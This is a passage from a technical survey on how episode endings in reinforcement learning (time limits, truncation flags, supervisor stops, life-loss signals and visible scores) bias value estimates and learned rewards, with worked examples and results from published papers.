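Random starting positions and sticky actions can reduce the risk by weakening the link between the clock and the agent's situation. Varying the time limit between episodes would also help. If some episodes last 200 steps and others 400, the agent can't tell from a display of "40 steps left" whether it has taken 160 steps or 360. Pardo's team did not test any of these methods for this purpose.

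A third option is to give the clock only to the value function. This works for balancing a pole, where the expected return changes over time but the right way to balance does not. It would fail in Queue of Cars, because the driver's best move depends on the countdown. Bootstrapping through an artificial limit avoids the shortcut, since neither the policy nor the value function needs a clock.

### Two flags instead of one

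For years, common software made the second remedy easy to miss. OpenAI's Gym, the toolkit that became Gymnasium, returned the same "done" signal whatever ended an episode. A separate entry in the extra information showed whether a time limit was the cause. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users did not know about this entry, partly because the documentation did not cover it. On 21 July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", and only one handled the two kinds of ending correctly.

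Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The correct learning target changed accordingly:

- old code: r + γ(1 − done)v(s′)
- new code: r + γ(1 − terminated)v(s′)

The old line of code leaves out future rewards at every timeout. The developers considered a signal that would carry the extra information but still act like a yes or no, and rejected it because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake. Returning five values instead of four made those programs fail, so their programmers had to look at the change.

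Whether a time limit counts as termination or truncation depends on the task, not on the flags. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a limit that is part of the task as termination, and says that the observation must then include the remaining time. Gymnasium has an add-on that adds the current step to the observation for this purpose. The guide counts other limits as truncation, along with a robot going out of bounds.

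Bootstrapping is less reliable when an episode ends because the agent has left the permitted area. After an ordinary timeout, the final state is usually one that the agent also passes through in the middle of other episodes, so later experience corrects its estimated value. A state beyond the boundary is always the last one, so the agent never learns what follows it, and the value it bootstraps from is an extrapolation that is never corrected. If this value is too high, the agent has a reason to leave the area.

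### Finding the right last observation

Separate flags help only if the learner bootstraps from the right state. Simulators now run thousands of copies of a task at once and restart each copy as soon as it finishes, so the observation that arrives after a timeout may show the start of the next episode. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) changed a popular software library for training legged robots so that it also passes on the observation from just before the restart.

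They also explain why the problem is harder for algorithms with a replay buffer. PPO discards each batch of experience soon after collecting it, so it can calculate the value of the final state immediately. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm they wanted to improve, samples the same stored step many times as its networks change, so a value calculated when the step was recorded soon becomes out of date. They therefore stored the final observation with a timeout flag and recalculated its value at every use.

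With the timeout correction and changes to how the agent explores and how quickly reward information spreads, SAC matched PPO on seven robots and beat it on the humanoid ones. The comparison tested all the changes together, so it is good evidence that the whole set works, but it doesn't show how much the timeout correction contributes.

A third kind of boundary comes from how learners collect data. PPO gathers play in windows of fixed length, and a window can end mid-episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, handles this case separately from terminations and truncations, which both keep the next episode's rewards from counting towards the current one. At the edge of a window, the episode continues, so the learner bootstraps as usual.

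*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping through time limits as "standard off-policy practice" and uses it without further argument.

### When bootstrapping goes wrong

Removing the time limit would avoid the problem, but the agent would lose the benefit of restarts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, adapted five MuJoCo tasks so that they never restarted, and trained four algorithms on each. In three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most of its 10 runs. Adding random restarts with a small probability at each step significantly improved performance overall. In Swimmer, SAC's gain over a random policy was about 15 times as large with restarts as without them.

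Wan and colleagues traced the benefit to two causes. Restarting frees an agent that is stuck, such as a humanoid that never gets off the ground. It also keeps the agent within a manageable range of states. The swimming robot's angle had no upper or lower bound, so without restarts the agent kept meeting angles it had never seen. When the researchers expressed the angle within a single turn, three of the four algorithms did far better with no restarts. Time limits are therefore worth keeping in training, so the learning target has to allow for them.

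Bootstrapping can mislead because the learner replaces missing experience with its own estimate. Pardo and colleagues warned that the method needs reliable predictions and suggested varied starting states to get them. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) estimates from recorded episodes how likely a robot arm is to complete a task. Some recordings ran out of time without success, and bootstrapping raised the estimates for states in them that looked similar to states in successful recordings. This is reasonable if the robot was nearly finished, but some of those states only looked similar, so they and the states leading up to them got estimates that were too optimistic. This is another case of state aliasing, caused here by the network treating different states as alike.

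*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes for longer to avoid relying on the estimate. If the reward never exceeds r_max, stopping n steps after the nominal limit leaves out at most r_max × γⁿ ÷ (1 − γ) of the return from any step before that limit. With a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 point, this takes 459 extra steps, which is a relatively small increase for an episode of 1,000 steps but a large one for an episode of 50.

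### Endings that an observer decides

A person who supervises the agent can also end an episode. A passenger may stop a self-driving car after several uncomfortable manoeuvres, and the last one may be no worse than the others. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled such an observer. Each action in each state has a hidden cost, and the observer adds up the costs so far. The probability of stopping at a given step is

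ρ(C − b), with ρ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where C is the total cost and b sets the observer's patience. With b = 6 and a cost of 1 per mistake, the observer stops a faultless driver with probability 0.25% at each step. After three mistakes the probability is 4.7%, and after six it is 50%. The road may look the same in all three cases, but the driver can expect about 400 more steps in the first and only 2 in the last. The missing part of the state is the observer's memory.

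The remedy resembles adding the remaining time to the agent's input, except that the agent has to estimate the missing number, which is the accumulated cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this cost is all the agent needs from the past. Their algorithm, TermPG, learns the costs from when the observer did and did not stop the agent, and adds the running total to the agent's input. It also uses the estimated probability of continuing as the discount factor, so future reward counts for less when a stop is likely.

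The researchers tested it in a driving game in which the agent earns points for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins, but the agent isn't told this. In the other, a model imitates human passengers, trained on 512 stops made by five people who had watched recorded driving. The table also includes a small version of Breakout with a simulated observer who dislikes certain paddle positions. The scores are averages over five runs and date from 2022.

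| Agent | Coins | Model of human stops | Small Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| With memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| TermPG with ordinary discounting | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

TermPG did best in all three versions, although its lead over the fixed penalty was small in the human version. The paper's statement that it doubled the best alternative's score with coins does not match these averages. Among four small Atari-style games, TermPG's largest gain was in Breakout. In Asterix, another of the four, it scored 1.0 against 0.9 for the fixed penalty.

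The agent with a memory could in principle have worked out the accumulated cost itself, but it did not learn to. Supplying the cost was not enough, because TermPG lost much of its advantage when it used an ordinary discount factor. The agent needed to know how close the observer was to stopping it, and its value estimates needed to allow for the stop.

*Q-OIL* (2026) supports the assumption that observers remember, using data on when human supervisors took over from an agent. The quality of the agent's current action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not the supervisor stepped in. Takeovers came after the agent's prospects had stalled or declined for several steps, so an agent that sees only the present scene cannot predict them well.

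### Whether a stop is really the end

Tennenholtz's agent gets no reward after a stop, so the learner treats the stop as a termination even though it comes from outside. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) argue for the opposite in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. In their experiments, a supervisor can press an emergency stop while a partly trained agent practises, and the agent receives −1 for each stop. The agent's objective also includes terms that keep it close to its original policy.

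Pronovost and colleagues first treated the stop as a termination in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with the penalty for a stop set to zero. The agent should have kept its original policy, because nothing rewarded a change. Instead, it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode cut off the rewards the agent could still earn from the other terms, so the ending itself acted as a large penalty. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treated stops as truncations and changed the target from −1 to −1 + γv(s′), which leaves the penalty at its intended size.

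These two papers prepare agents for different situations, so they disagree less than they seem to. When a passenger ends the ride, the reward ends too. Pronovost's supervisor is present only in training, and the researchers measured success without one, so the finished agent can still earn reward past the point where the supervisor would have stopped it. As with time limits, the test is whether the observer will still be there when the agent does its job. If so, the agent should learn to foresee a stop as an ending, and if not, the learner should count the reward expected after it.

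Some interruptions fit neither the rule for terminations nor the rule for timeouts. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale model car to drive fast on a real track. After a collision, a separate controller steers the car back to a drivable position within a few seconds, and driving resumes. Treating the collision as a termination removes all the reward the car would earn after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty", and it is largest when recovery is fastest. Treating the collision as a timeout penalizes it too little, because it ignores the time lost.

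ReBound bootstraps from the state after recovery and discounts that state's value by the time recovery took. Suppose driving on is worth 50 points, γ is 0.99 and recovery takes 60 steps, which is 3 seconds at the car's 20 decisions per second. The collision step then adds nothing for future driving if the learner treats it as a termination, 49.5 points if it treats it as a timeout, and 0.99⁶¹ × 50 = 27.1 points under ReBound. Honda's team report that ReBound learned to drive substantially faster than the conventional methods, both in simulation and on the real car. ReBound also subtracts a learned estimate of the average reward from every reward, which makes learning more stable, so the new target may not account for the whole improvement.

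## Episode endings that reveal what is rewarded

When an agent receives the true reward, an ending only changes how much of that reward is still to come, but when the reward is hidden or learned, the ending can reveal part of the task. For example, episodes with the simulated robot Hopper stop when it falls, so an agent that earns the same small amount at every step, whatever it does, earns the most by staying upright. It will look competent to anyone who measures how long it lasts, although the information about hopping comes from the rule for ending the episode and not from its reward.

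### The sign of a constant reward

Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and can end the episode now or play on. The learner assigns zero value to whatever follows an ending, as is usual for terminations. If the learned reward is +0.1 at every step, playing on earns +1.0 and ending now earns 0, so the agent plays on. If the learned reward is −0.1, playing on earns −1.0, so the agent ends the episode. The choice depends only on the sign of the reward. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the 1.0 to 0.96 but doesn't change the choice.

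A reward model that has learned something useful can fail in the same way. Suppose it gives 0.3 to each step of good walking and 0.1 to each step of poor walking. Now subtract 0.4 from every step:

| Behaviour over 10 steps | Original total | Total after subtracting 0.4 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk well | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Walk poorly | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 |

Both versions rank good walking above poor walking by the same margin, but the second teaches the robot to fall on purpose. If every episode lasted 10 steps, the subtraction would lower every total by 4.0 and leave the best behavior unchanged. The reward's zero point matters only when the agent can affect the episode's length.

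Some methods of learning a reward do not determine this zero point. Preference learning compares only the total rewards of two equally long clips, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the comparison. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* acknowledges that the comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the rewards, and its software shifts the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

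### Rewards from a discriminator

Adversarial imitation learning, the kind of method that Tucker and colleagues used on video games, makes the sign depend on a formula. Let D be the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. (Some papers use D for the opposite probability.) The best-known method of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), has been used with two reward formulas, and a related method called AIRL uses a third:

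| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three give more reward to steps that resemble the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step adds to the agent's total reward, while log D is always negative, so every extra step reduces it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent does with the positive reward formula and no imitation. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent earned 0.69 at every step and received no information from the expert. On Hopper it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. Part of that score comes from the bonus for staying upright in Hopper's true reward.

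The untrained version also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, and they note that cloning is competitive when given complete ones.

The same formula fails when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov's team give an example with a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from start to middle to goal, while a slower agent goes back from the middle to the start once before it finishes.

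A fully trained discriminator compares how often each step occurs on the two paths. The step from start to middle makes up half of each path, so D = 1/2. The final step makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so there D = 0. The positive formula therefore pays 0.69, 1.10 and 0 for these steps. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are logarithms to base 10.) With γ = 0.99, the two paths are worth:

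- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- dawdler: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent that dawdles gets more total reward from the discriminator than the expert does. The expert's path would get more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last step, but it is actually 63%.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is negative on most steps early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy agent and gives it a low D. The agent can then learn to end its episodes early before it has learned to imitate anything.

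### Paying the agent after the end

These biases arise because the learner assigns zero to everything after an ending. Zero is the best possible outcome when all other rewards are negative and the worst when they are all positive.

Kostrikov's team replaced the zero with a learned reward. After a real ending, the agent moves into an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself, whatever the agent does. The software adds this state to the expert's recordings and to the agent's, marked by one extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator then judges the absorbing state like any other. The return from the last real step T becomes

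R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

where s_a is the absorbing state.

If every state, including the absorbing state entered when an episode ends, gives a reward of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent's expected return is 10 whether it continues or stops. A constant reward therefore no longer favours either, and the agent's incentive to continue or stop depends on the expert's behaviour. If the expert's episodes end at a goal and the agent's drag on, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the expert and rewards the agent for reaching it. If only the agent's episodes end, because it falls and the expert doesn't, the absorbing state gives little reward and the agent has a reason to avoid falling.

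The discounted rewards from the absorbing state sum to γr(s_a) ÷ (1 − γ), so the software could add that amount at the end of each episode. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than learning the state's value by bootstrapping, which their method does instead. The method adds the absorbing state only after terminations.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. People gave the demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With the positive formula and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Adding the absorbing state let it learn quickly.

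### One algorithm, opposite biases

The sign problem is hard to notice in an ordinary benchmark because a biased method does well wherever its bias suits the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced small tests that each isolate one fault. Two of them adapt the three-state example.

In both EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, the agent can move back and forth between two states until 10 steps have passed, or leave from the second state and end the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at the first opportunity. The learning algorithms aren't given these rewards. The imitation methods get demonstrations from an optimal expert instead.

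Freire and colleagues ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only on Hopper would have concluded that either of the first two imitated well, and might have concluded from the third that GAIL doesn't work there. Random play is a useful baseline in EarlyTerm− because a random agent leaves fairly soon by accident, whereas one with a survival bias stays to the end.

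The tests also exposed a fault in preference learning. Freire's team used an implementation that compared clips of equal length, with the true reward in place of a human judge. In EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, every step gives the same reward, so all clips tie and the comparisons contain no information. The preference formula doesn't set a zero point for reward either, so the reward network's random starting weights determined whether the agent stayed or left. As a result, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

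### Endings that do not mean success

EarlyTerm− has only one way to end the episode, but in real tasks an episode may end because the agent succeeded or because it broke something. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argued in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that a negative reward in such tasks pushes the agent towards whichever ending is nearest.

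They first worked out when a positive reward makes it worthwhile for an agent to delay finishing. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert until the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions without ever finishing. The expert's last step earns R once, while the loop earns γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + …, which is about 50R when γ is 0.99. Looping earns more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and in practice γ is almost always higher.

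As a remedy, Jena and colleagues propose a *neutral* reward, which can be positive or negative, using AIRL's formula. A perfect discriminator then gives +R for right actions and −R for wrong ones. The loop earns −R + γR − γ²R + …, or about −0.5R, so finishing is better. Ending the episode early with a wrong action earns −R, which is also worse than finishing. This argument assumes a perfect discriminator, and it does not cover early training, when Kostrikov's team expect most rewards to be negative.

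The experiment used five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but this counts as success only if the agent opened the red door first. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal or a pool of lava. The table gives success rates from three training runs with 20 test episodes each. "Untrained" means that the discriminator's output stayed at 0.5.

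| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, untrained | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive reward almost never led to success, and its episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks. With the untrained negative reward, the agent solved Empty every time, although it had learned nothing from the expert. This reward favored ending the episode, and reaching the goal was the only way to end it early. In RedBlueDoors the same agent always failed, presumably because it went straight for the blue door. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues explain that it opened the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. They report 0.25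 for this case in the text but 0.38 in the table.

With the absorbing state, the agent succeeded in GoToDoor about as often as one that picks a door at random. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the discriminator cannot give that state a lower reward after the agent opens the wrong door. It can lower the reward only for the step that opened the door. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.69 per step in the absorbing state adds up to about 69 points, while the difference between a step with D = 0.9 and one with D = 0.1 is only 2.2 points. The agent therefore gains far more from ending the episode than from ending it correctly. Letting the absorbing state record which ending occurred might fix this, but Jena's team did not try it. They also wrote their own version of the method and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Kostrikov's team, which may explain some of the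 shortfall.

The neutral reward had the best or joint best result in every task, but its lead over the trained negative reward is less certain. The gap is about seven episodes in DistShift and only about two out of 60 in GoToDoor, where three training runs are too few to show that the ranking would hold. The evidence against the positive reward in these tasks is much stronger.

### A larger comparison

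Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varying over 50 design choices at once. The ten tasks used simulated robots and demonstrations from either a trained agent or a person. In five of them, the episode ends when the robot falls or drops a pen, so longer episodes usually mean better behaviour. For each design choice, the researchers reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random settings of everything else.

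In those five tasks, the positive reward did much better than the others when there was no absorbing state, but it lost this advantage once the researchers added one. They concluded that the reward's bias had driven much of the learning, more than imitation of the expert had. With the absorbing state, AIRL's reward did best on all tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly behind. The positive reward did best with human demonstrations.

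Orsini and colleagues call an explicit absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length. But their variable-length tasks all reward survival, so they did not test tasks where an agent should finish quickly or choose between good and bad endings. Jena's results suggest that an absorbing state is less reliable in such tasks. The way the software rescaled the observations also often mattered much more than the choice of reward formula.

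An ending can create the same bias without any discriminator, as it did in the Lunar Lander experiment by Pronovost and colleagues.

### Preference learning without endings

Christiano's team removed variable-length episodes in 2017 because they were concerned that an episode's ending gives the agent information about the task even when it cannot see the reward. An agent that used this information would wrongly appear to have learned from human judgements alone. The team also covered the score, but doing so would not have hidden the endings.

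In the standard robotics tasks, an episode ends when certain measurements leave a permitted range, for example when the robot falls over. Christiano's team instead let the episode continue and changed the true reward to include a penalty for leaving the range. The agent never saw this penalty directly, so it had to learn from comparisons between clips that being on the floor was worse than standing.

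In the Atari games, the emulator still restarted after a game was over, but the learner received no signal for a lost life or a finished game. It treated all of training as one continuous episode. The penalty for dying is then whatever the agent loses by being sent back to the start, which the learner has to work out from experience.

People who compared the clips supplied the missing information. The researchers told them that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad", and that a clip that begins after the death should count as average play. Some experiments replaced the people with a program that preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In a game like Breakout, where losing a life doesn't lower the score, a death itself would not have affected this program's choice. The researchers therefore added a penalty at the end of each episode in every game except Pong. They don't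 explain the exception, but a game of Pong ends when either side has won, so the ending alone doesn't show whether the agent played badly.

In the same paper, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about an hour of human feedback. A backflip turns the robot upside down, and the standard rule would probably have counted that as a fall and ended the episode. That rule is meant for the task of hopping forwards, so it would have hindered a person trying to teach something else.

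The paper does not compare these versions with ones that kept the original endings, so it gives no estimate of how much the endings would have helped or harmed. It is also unclear whether the Atari agents' episodes ended when a life was lost. The appendix describes the removal of life-loss signals, but later lists ending episodes at a lost life among the standard settings for these agents. The list may repeat the usual software settings, which the researchers then changed.

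### Curiosity and the "done" signal

Some researchers train agents with no reward from the task at all. A common substitute is *curiosity*, in which the agent earns reward when it fails to predict what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error of the prediction:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a the action, and x′ the next observation. The function φ turns an image into a short list of numbers, and f is trained to predict that list. A squared error can't be negative, so with ordinary episode endings this reward is a survival bonus as well as a measure of curiosity. A reader couldn't tell from a good game score which of the two produced it.

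Burda's team state that the end-of-episode signal, usually called "done", can often leak information about the true reward. For example, they say that giving an agent +1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some Atari games. One is Breakout, where the agent has to keep returning the ball to stay alive and breaks bricks in the process. If the artificial reward were negative, the agent would try to finish the game as fast as possible. The paper gives no score for the +1 agent, so the claim about high scores rests on the researchers' experience.

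The Breakout example also depends on the ball being served, since an agent rewarded only for staying alive could otherwise survive until the time limit by never pressing fire. The Stable-Baselines3 library includes an option that prevents this by pressing fire after each reset in games of this kind.

Burda and colleagues removed the "done" signal and always bootstrapped from the next state, even after a death. In their words, death became "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still avoided dying. It sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it gave them little reward.

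The study covered 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Without any game reward or end-of-episode signal, agents collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games when φ was trained to keep what the agent can control, and in 70% when φ was a fixed random network. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. These figures are from 2018 and only compare the agents with random play, which is a weak baseline. They show that the "done" signal was not the only reason curious agents score points.

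Without the "done" signal, agents still had some incentive to prolong a game. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached its limit and began to change the background colours at random. A restart that returns the agent to a familiar screen still works as a mild penalty for dying. That penalty comes from the game, whereas the zero after a "done" signal comes from the learning algorithm.

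### Losing a life as an ending

Atari researchers have also ended training episodes before the game was over. In many games the player has several lives, and losing one often leaves the score unchanged, so the reward alone gives the agent little reason to avoid it. In the 2015 version of DQN, Mnih and colleagues therefore ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but tested the agent on complete games.

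A small piece of software called a wrapper usually makes a lost life count as the end of an episode. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* describes one named EpisodicLifeEnv, which reports an ending when a life is lost but restarts the game only when no lives remain, so the agent can still reach the later parts of a game. Its documented purpose is to help value estimation. With the wrapper on, an agent about to die learns to expect almost no further reward, instead of counting what it might earn in its next life. This implied penalty is large in games where the agent expects to earn a lot, but in games where it expects to lose points, the same rule would make dying attractive.

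Machado and colleagues advised against using the life-loss signal, though they accepted that without it agents often struggle to learn what losing a life means. The Atari collection was meant to test whether one method can learn many games without information specific to any one of them, which a life counter provides. They also doubted that the signal helps, citing a 2016 report by Bellemare and colleagues that it can reduce performance.

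*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) takes the same position and agrees that the signal teaches agents to value their lives. It also gives a reason not to reward survival for its own sake. In Kangaroo, an agent can go round in circles without the game ever ending, so the review argues for limiting episodes to 30 minutes.

The most direct measurement comes from *Dopamine*, which trained agents with both settings and averaged five runs of each. Ending episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. The choice could change reported performance dramatically, although it mattered less for DQN than for a newer agent. *Dopamine* gives learning curves for only a few games, so its results don't show how often the signal helps across the whole collection. It cites Bellemare's report that the signal hurts performance in other games, and attributes this to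 the agent's inability to learn what really follows a lost life. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) makes the stronger claim that ending episodes at a lost life is detrimental, because an agent may learn to avoid dying rather than to score. It presents this as a general point, not as a result of its own test.

The two settings make it hard to compare published scores. *Dopamine* lists the settings behind four well-known agents, DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, all of which ended training episodes at each lost life. Its own default is to end them when the game ends. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation for an older release describes the life-loss signal as on by default. Someone who trains the same algorithm with the default settings of two libraries may therefore give one agent a hint about the task that the other never receives.

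## Removing the signals and what removal costs

An experimenter can turn off a life-loss flag by changing one software setting. A score or clock drawn into the game's image is harder to remove, because the experimenter has to edit the image without deleting something the agent needs.

### Five treatments

Suppose a player has 40 points and earns 20 more at step 10. The table shows what the learner would see in the score area under four treatments. A fifth treatment, cropping, removes the score area from the image.

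| Step | Original | Masked | Frozen | Randomised | Delayed by 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | black | 0 | 17 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | black | 0 | 82 | 40 |
| 11 | 60 | black | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 12 | 60 | black | 0 | 64 | 40 |
| 13 | 60 | black | 0 | 9 | 60 |

*Masking* covers chosen rectangles of the screen with a single colour and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This hides the score, but in Seaquest the reserve submarines still roughly indicate it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest*, the player gets an extra submarine for every 10,000 points, and the screen shows up to six in reserve. The expert in Ibarz's recordings scored enough for five to ten extra submarines per game, so a reward model could detect many of them arriving even with the score covered.

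*Cropping* removes a whole strip of the screen. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, cropped Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders to the playing field before the usual shrinking, so that participants in their user study couldn't tell from the score and lives which agent was doing better. Cropping also makes the remaining objects larger in the resized image. If it removes 34 of the 210 rows and the software shrinks the rest to 84, every object comes out 19% taller than without the crop.

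Cropping out the score can also remove useful displays in the same strip. In Beam Rider, according to Weitkamp and colleagues, the number of remaining enemies appears at the top left of the screen and the remaining torpedoes at the top right. The enemy count leaks reward information, but the torpedo icons show whether the agent still has the only weapon that destroys certain enemies. Cropping the top of the screen removes both, while a mask can cover the count and leave the torpedoes visible.

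*Freezing* replaces the number with a fixed one, such as 0. For a network trained from scratch, this is equivalent to a mask. Freezing is more useful for testing a network that learned with the score visible, because the network saw 0s during training but not black rectangles. But a frozen score also gives false information, so a Pong agent that always sees 0–0 may behave as if the match had just begun.

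*Randomising* the display replaces its contents with numbers chosen without regard to the game, so the network gains nothing by reading them during training. The timing of the changes has to be random too, because a display that redraws only when the player scores still shows when reward arrives. Randomising is a bad choice for the curiosity-driven agents that Burda's team studied, because random digits are unpredictable and would keep giving them reward.

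*Delaying* the display means showing an old score. A one-step delay in Breakout was enough to stop Michaud's reward model from using the display, but a delay gives little protection when the model learns from totals over clips. In a clip of 25 steps, a score shown three steps late still includes every gain from the first 22. Delay also does not address the number of digits, which worried Brown's team.

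### What still gets through

Points often coincide with some other change on the screen. When the player hits a fish in Seaquest, the fish disappears, and a reward model should use that change because shooting fish is part of the task. But it should not rely on a flash that the game adds whenever it awards points, because another version of the game may not have it.

Preprocessing removes only some flashes. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* repeats each action for four frames, ignores the first two, and keeps the brighter value of each pixel from the last two. A bright flash therefore reaches the learner about half the time if it lasts one frame, and always if it lasts three.

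Masking the screen does not remove the life count from the extra information supplied alongside the image. The Farama Foundation recommends watching this count in games that need a button press after each lost life, but the experimenter has to make sure that the learner never receives it.

A clock is the hardest signal to remove completely, because some networks can learn to keep time without it. A *recurrent network* passes information from each step to the next, so it can learn to count steps from the start of an episode. In the corridor with two pits, it could jump on its 5th and 12th steps with no clock on the screen. The Farama Foundation's code starts each game by doing nothing for a random 1 to 30 frames. If enemies move on a fixed schedule, this shifts their movements by up to seven decisions relative to the network's count. The delay does not help in the corridor, where nothing happens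 until the agent moves.

### The score mask in seals

The seals package provides test environments for algorithms that learn a reward or imitate an expert. Its MaskScoreWrapper sits between the game and the learner and covers rectangles chosen by the experimenter in every image, using black unless another colour is set. The documentation gives the game score and the enemy ship count as examples of what to cover. The reward, the end-of-episode signal and the extra information pass through unchanged.

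Each rectangle has an "x" range and a "y" range, but in the code x counts rows from the top and y counts columns from the left, the reverse of the usual convention. If the score digits in Breakout filled rows 5 to 14 and columns 36 to 79 of the 210 by 160 screen, the rectangle would be x = (5, 15) and y = (36, 80), since the ranges exclude their last number. It would cover 440 of 33,600 pixels, or 1.3% of the image. Swapping the two ranges would black out a narrow strip on the left side of the screen and leave the score visible.

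The mask also has to be applied after the Farama Foundation's preprocessing, which discards the image that the game environment returns and copies the screen directly from the emulator. A mask applied before this step has no effect, and the program gives no warning. In our example, the digits in the preprocessed 84 by 84 image occupy rows 2 to 5 exactly, but their left edge falls at column 18.9. Rounding this up to 19 would leave column 18 unmasked, and a tenth of its brightness comes from the digits. It is safer to round outwards and use x = (2, 6) and y = (18, 42).

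Using the seals package, published by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (HumanCompatibleAI), does not guarantee a hidden score. According to *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the package removes side channels from the MuJoCo tasks and gives Atari games constant-length episodes, but most Atari environments still show the score. The package's *Releases* page lists masks for seven Atari games, added in version 0.2. Notes on a 2023 code change also mention an environment called Casino-Unmasked-v5, so the package seems to label at least some of the versions that keep their displays.

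### The Atari tutorial in imitation

The same group's *imitation* library contains algorithms for learning rewards. Its Atari example, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, trains a reward model on Asteroids. It uses one tool from seals, the AutoResetWrapper, but not the score mask, and starts from the ordinary version of the game.

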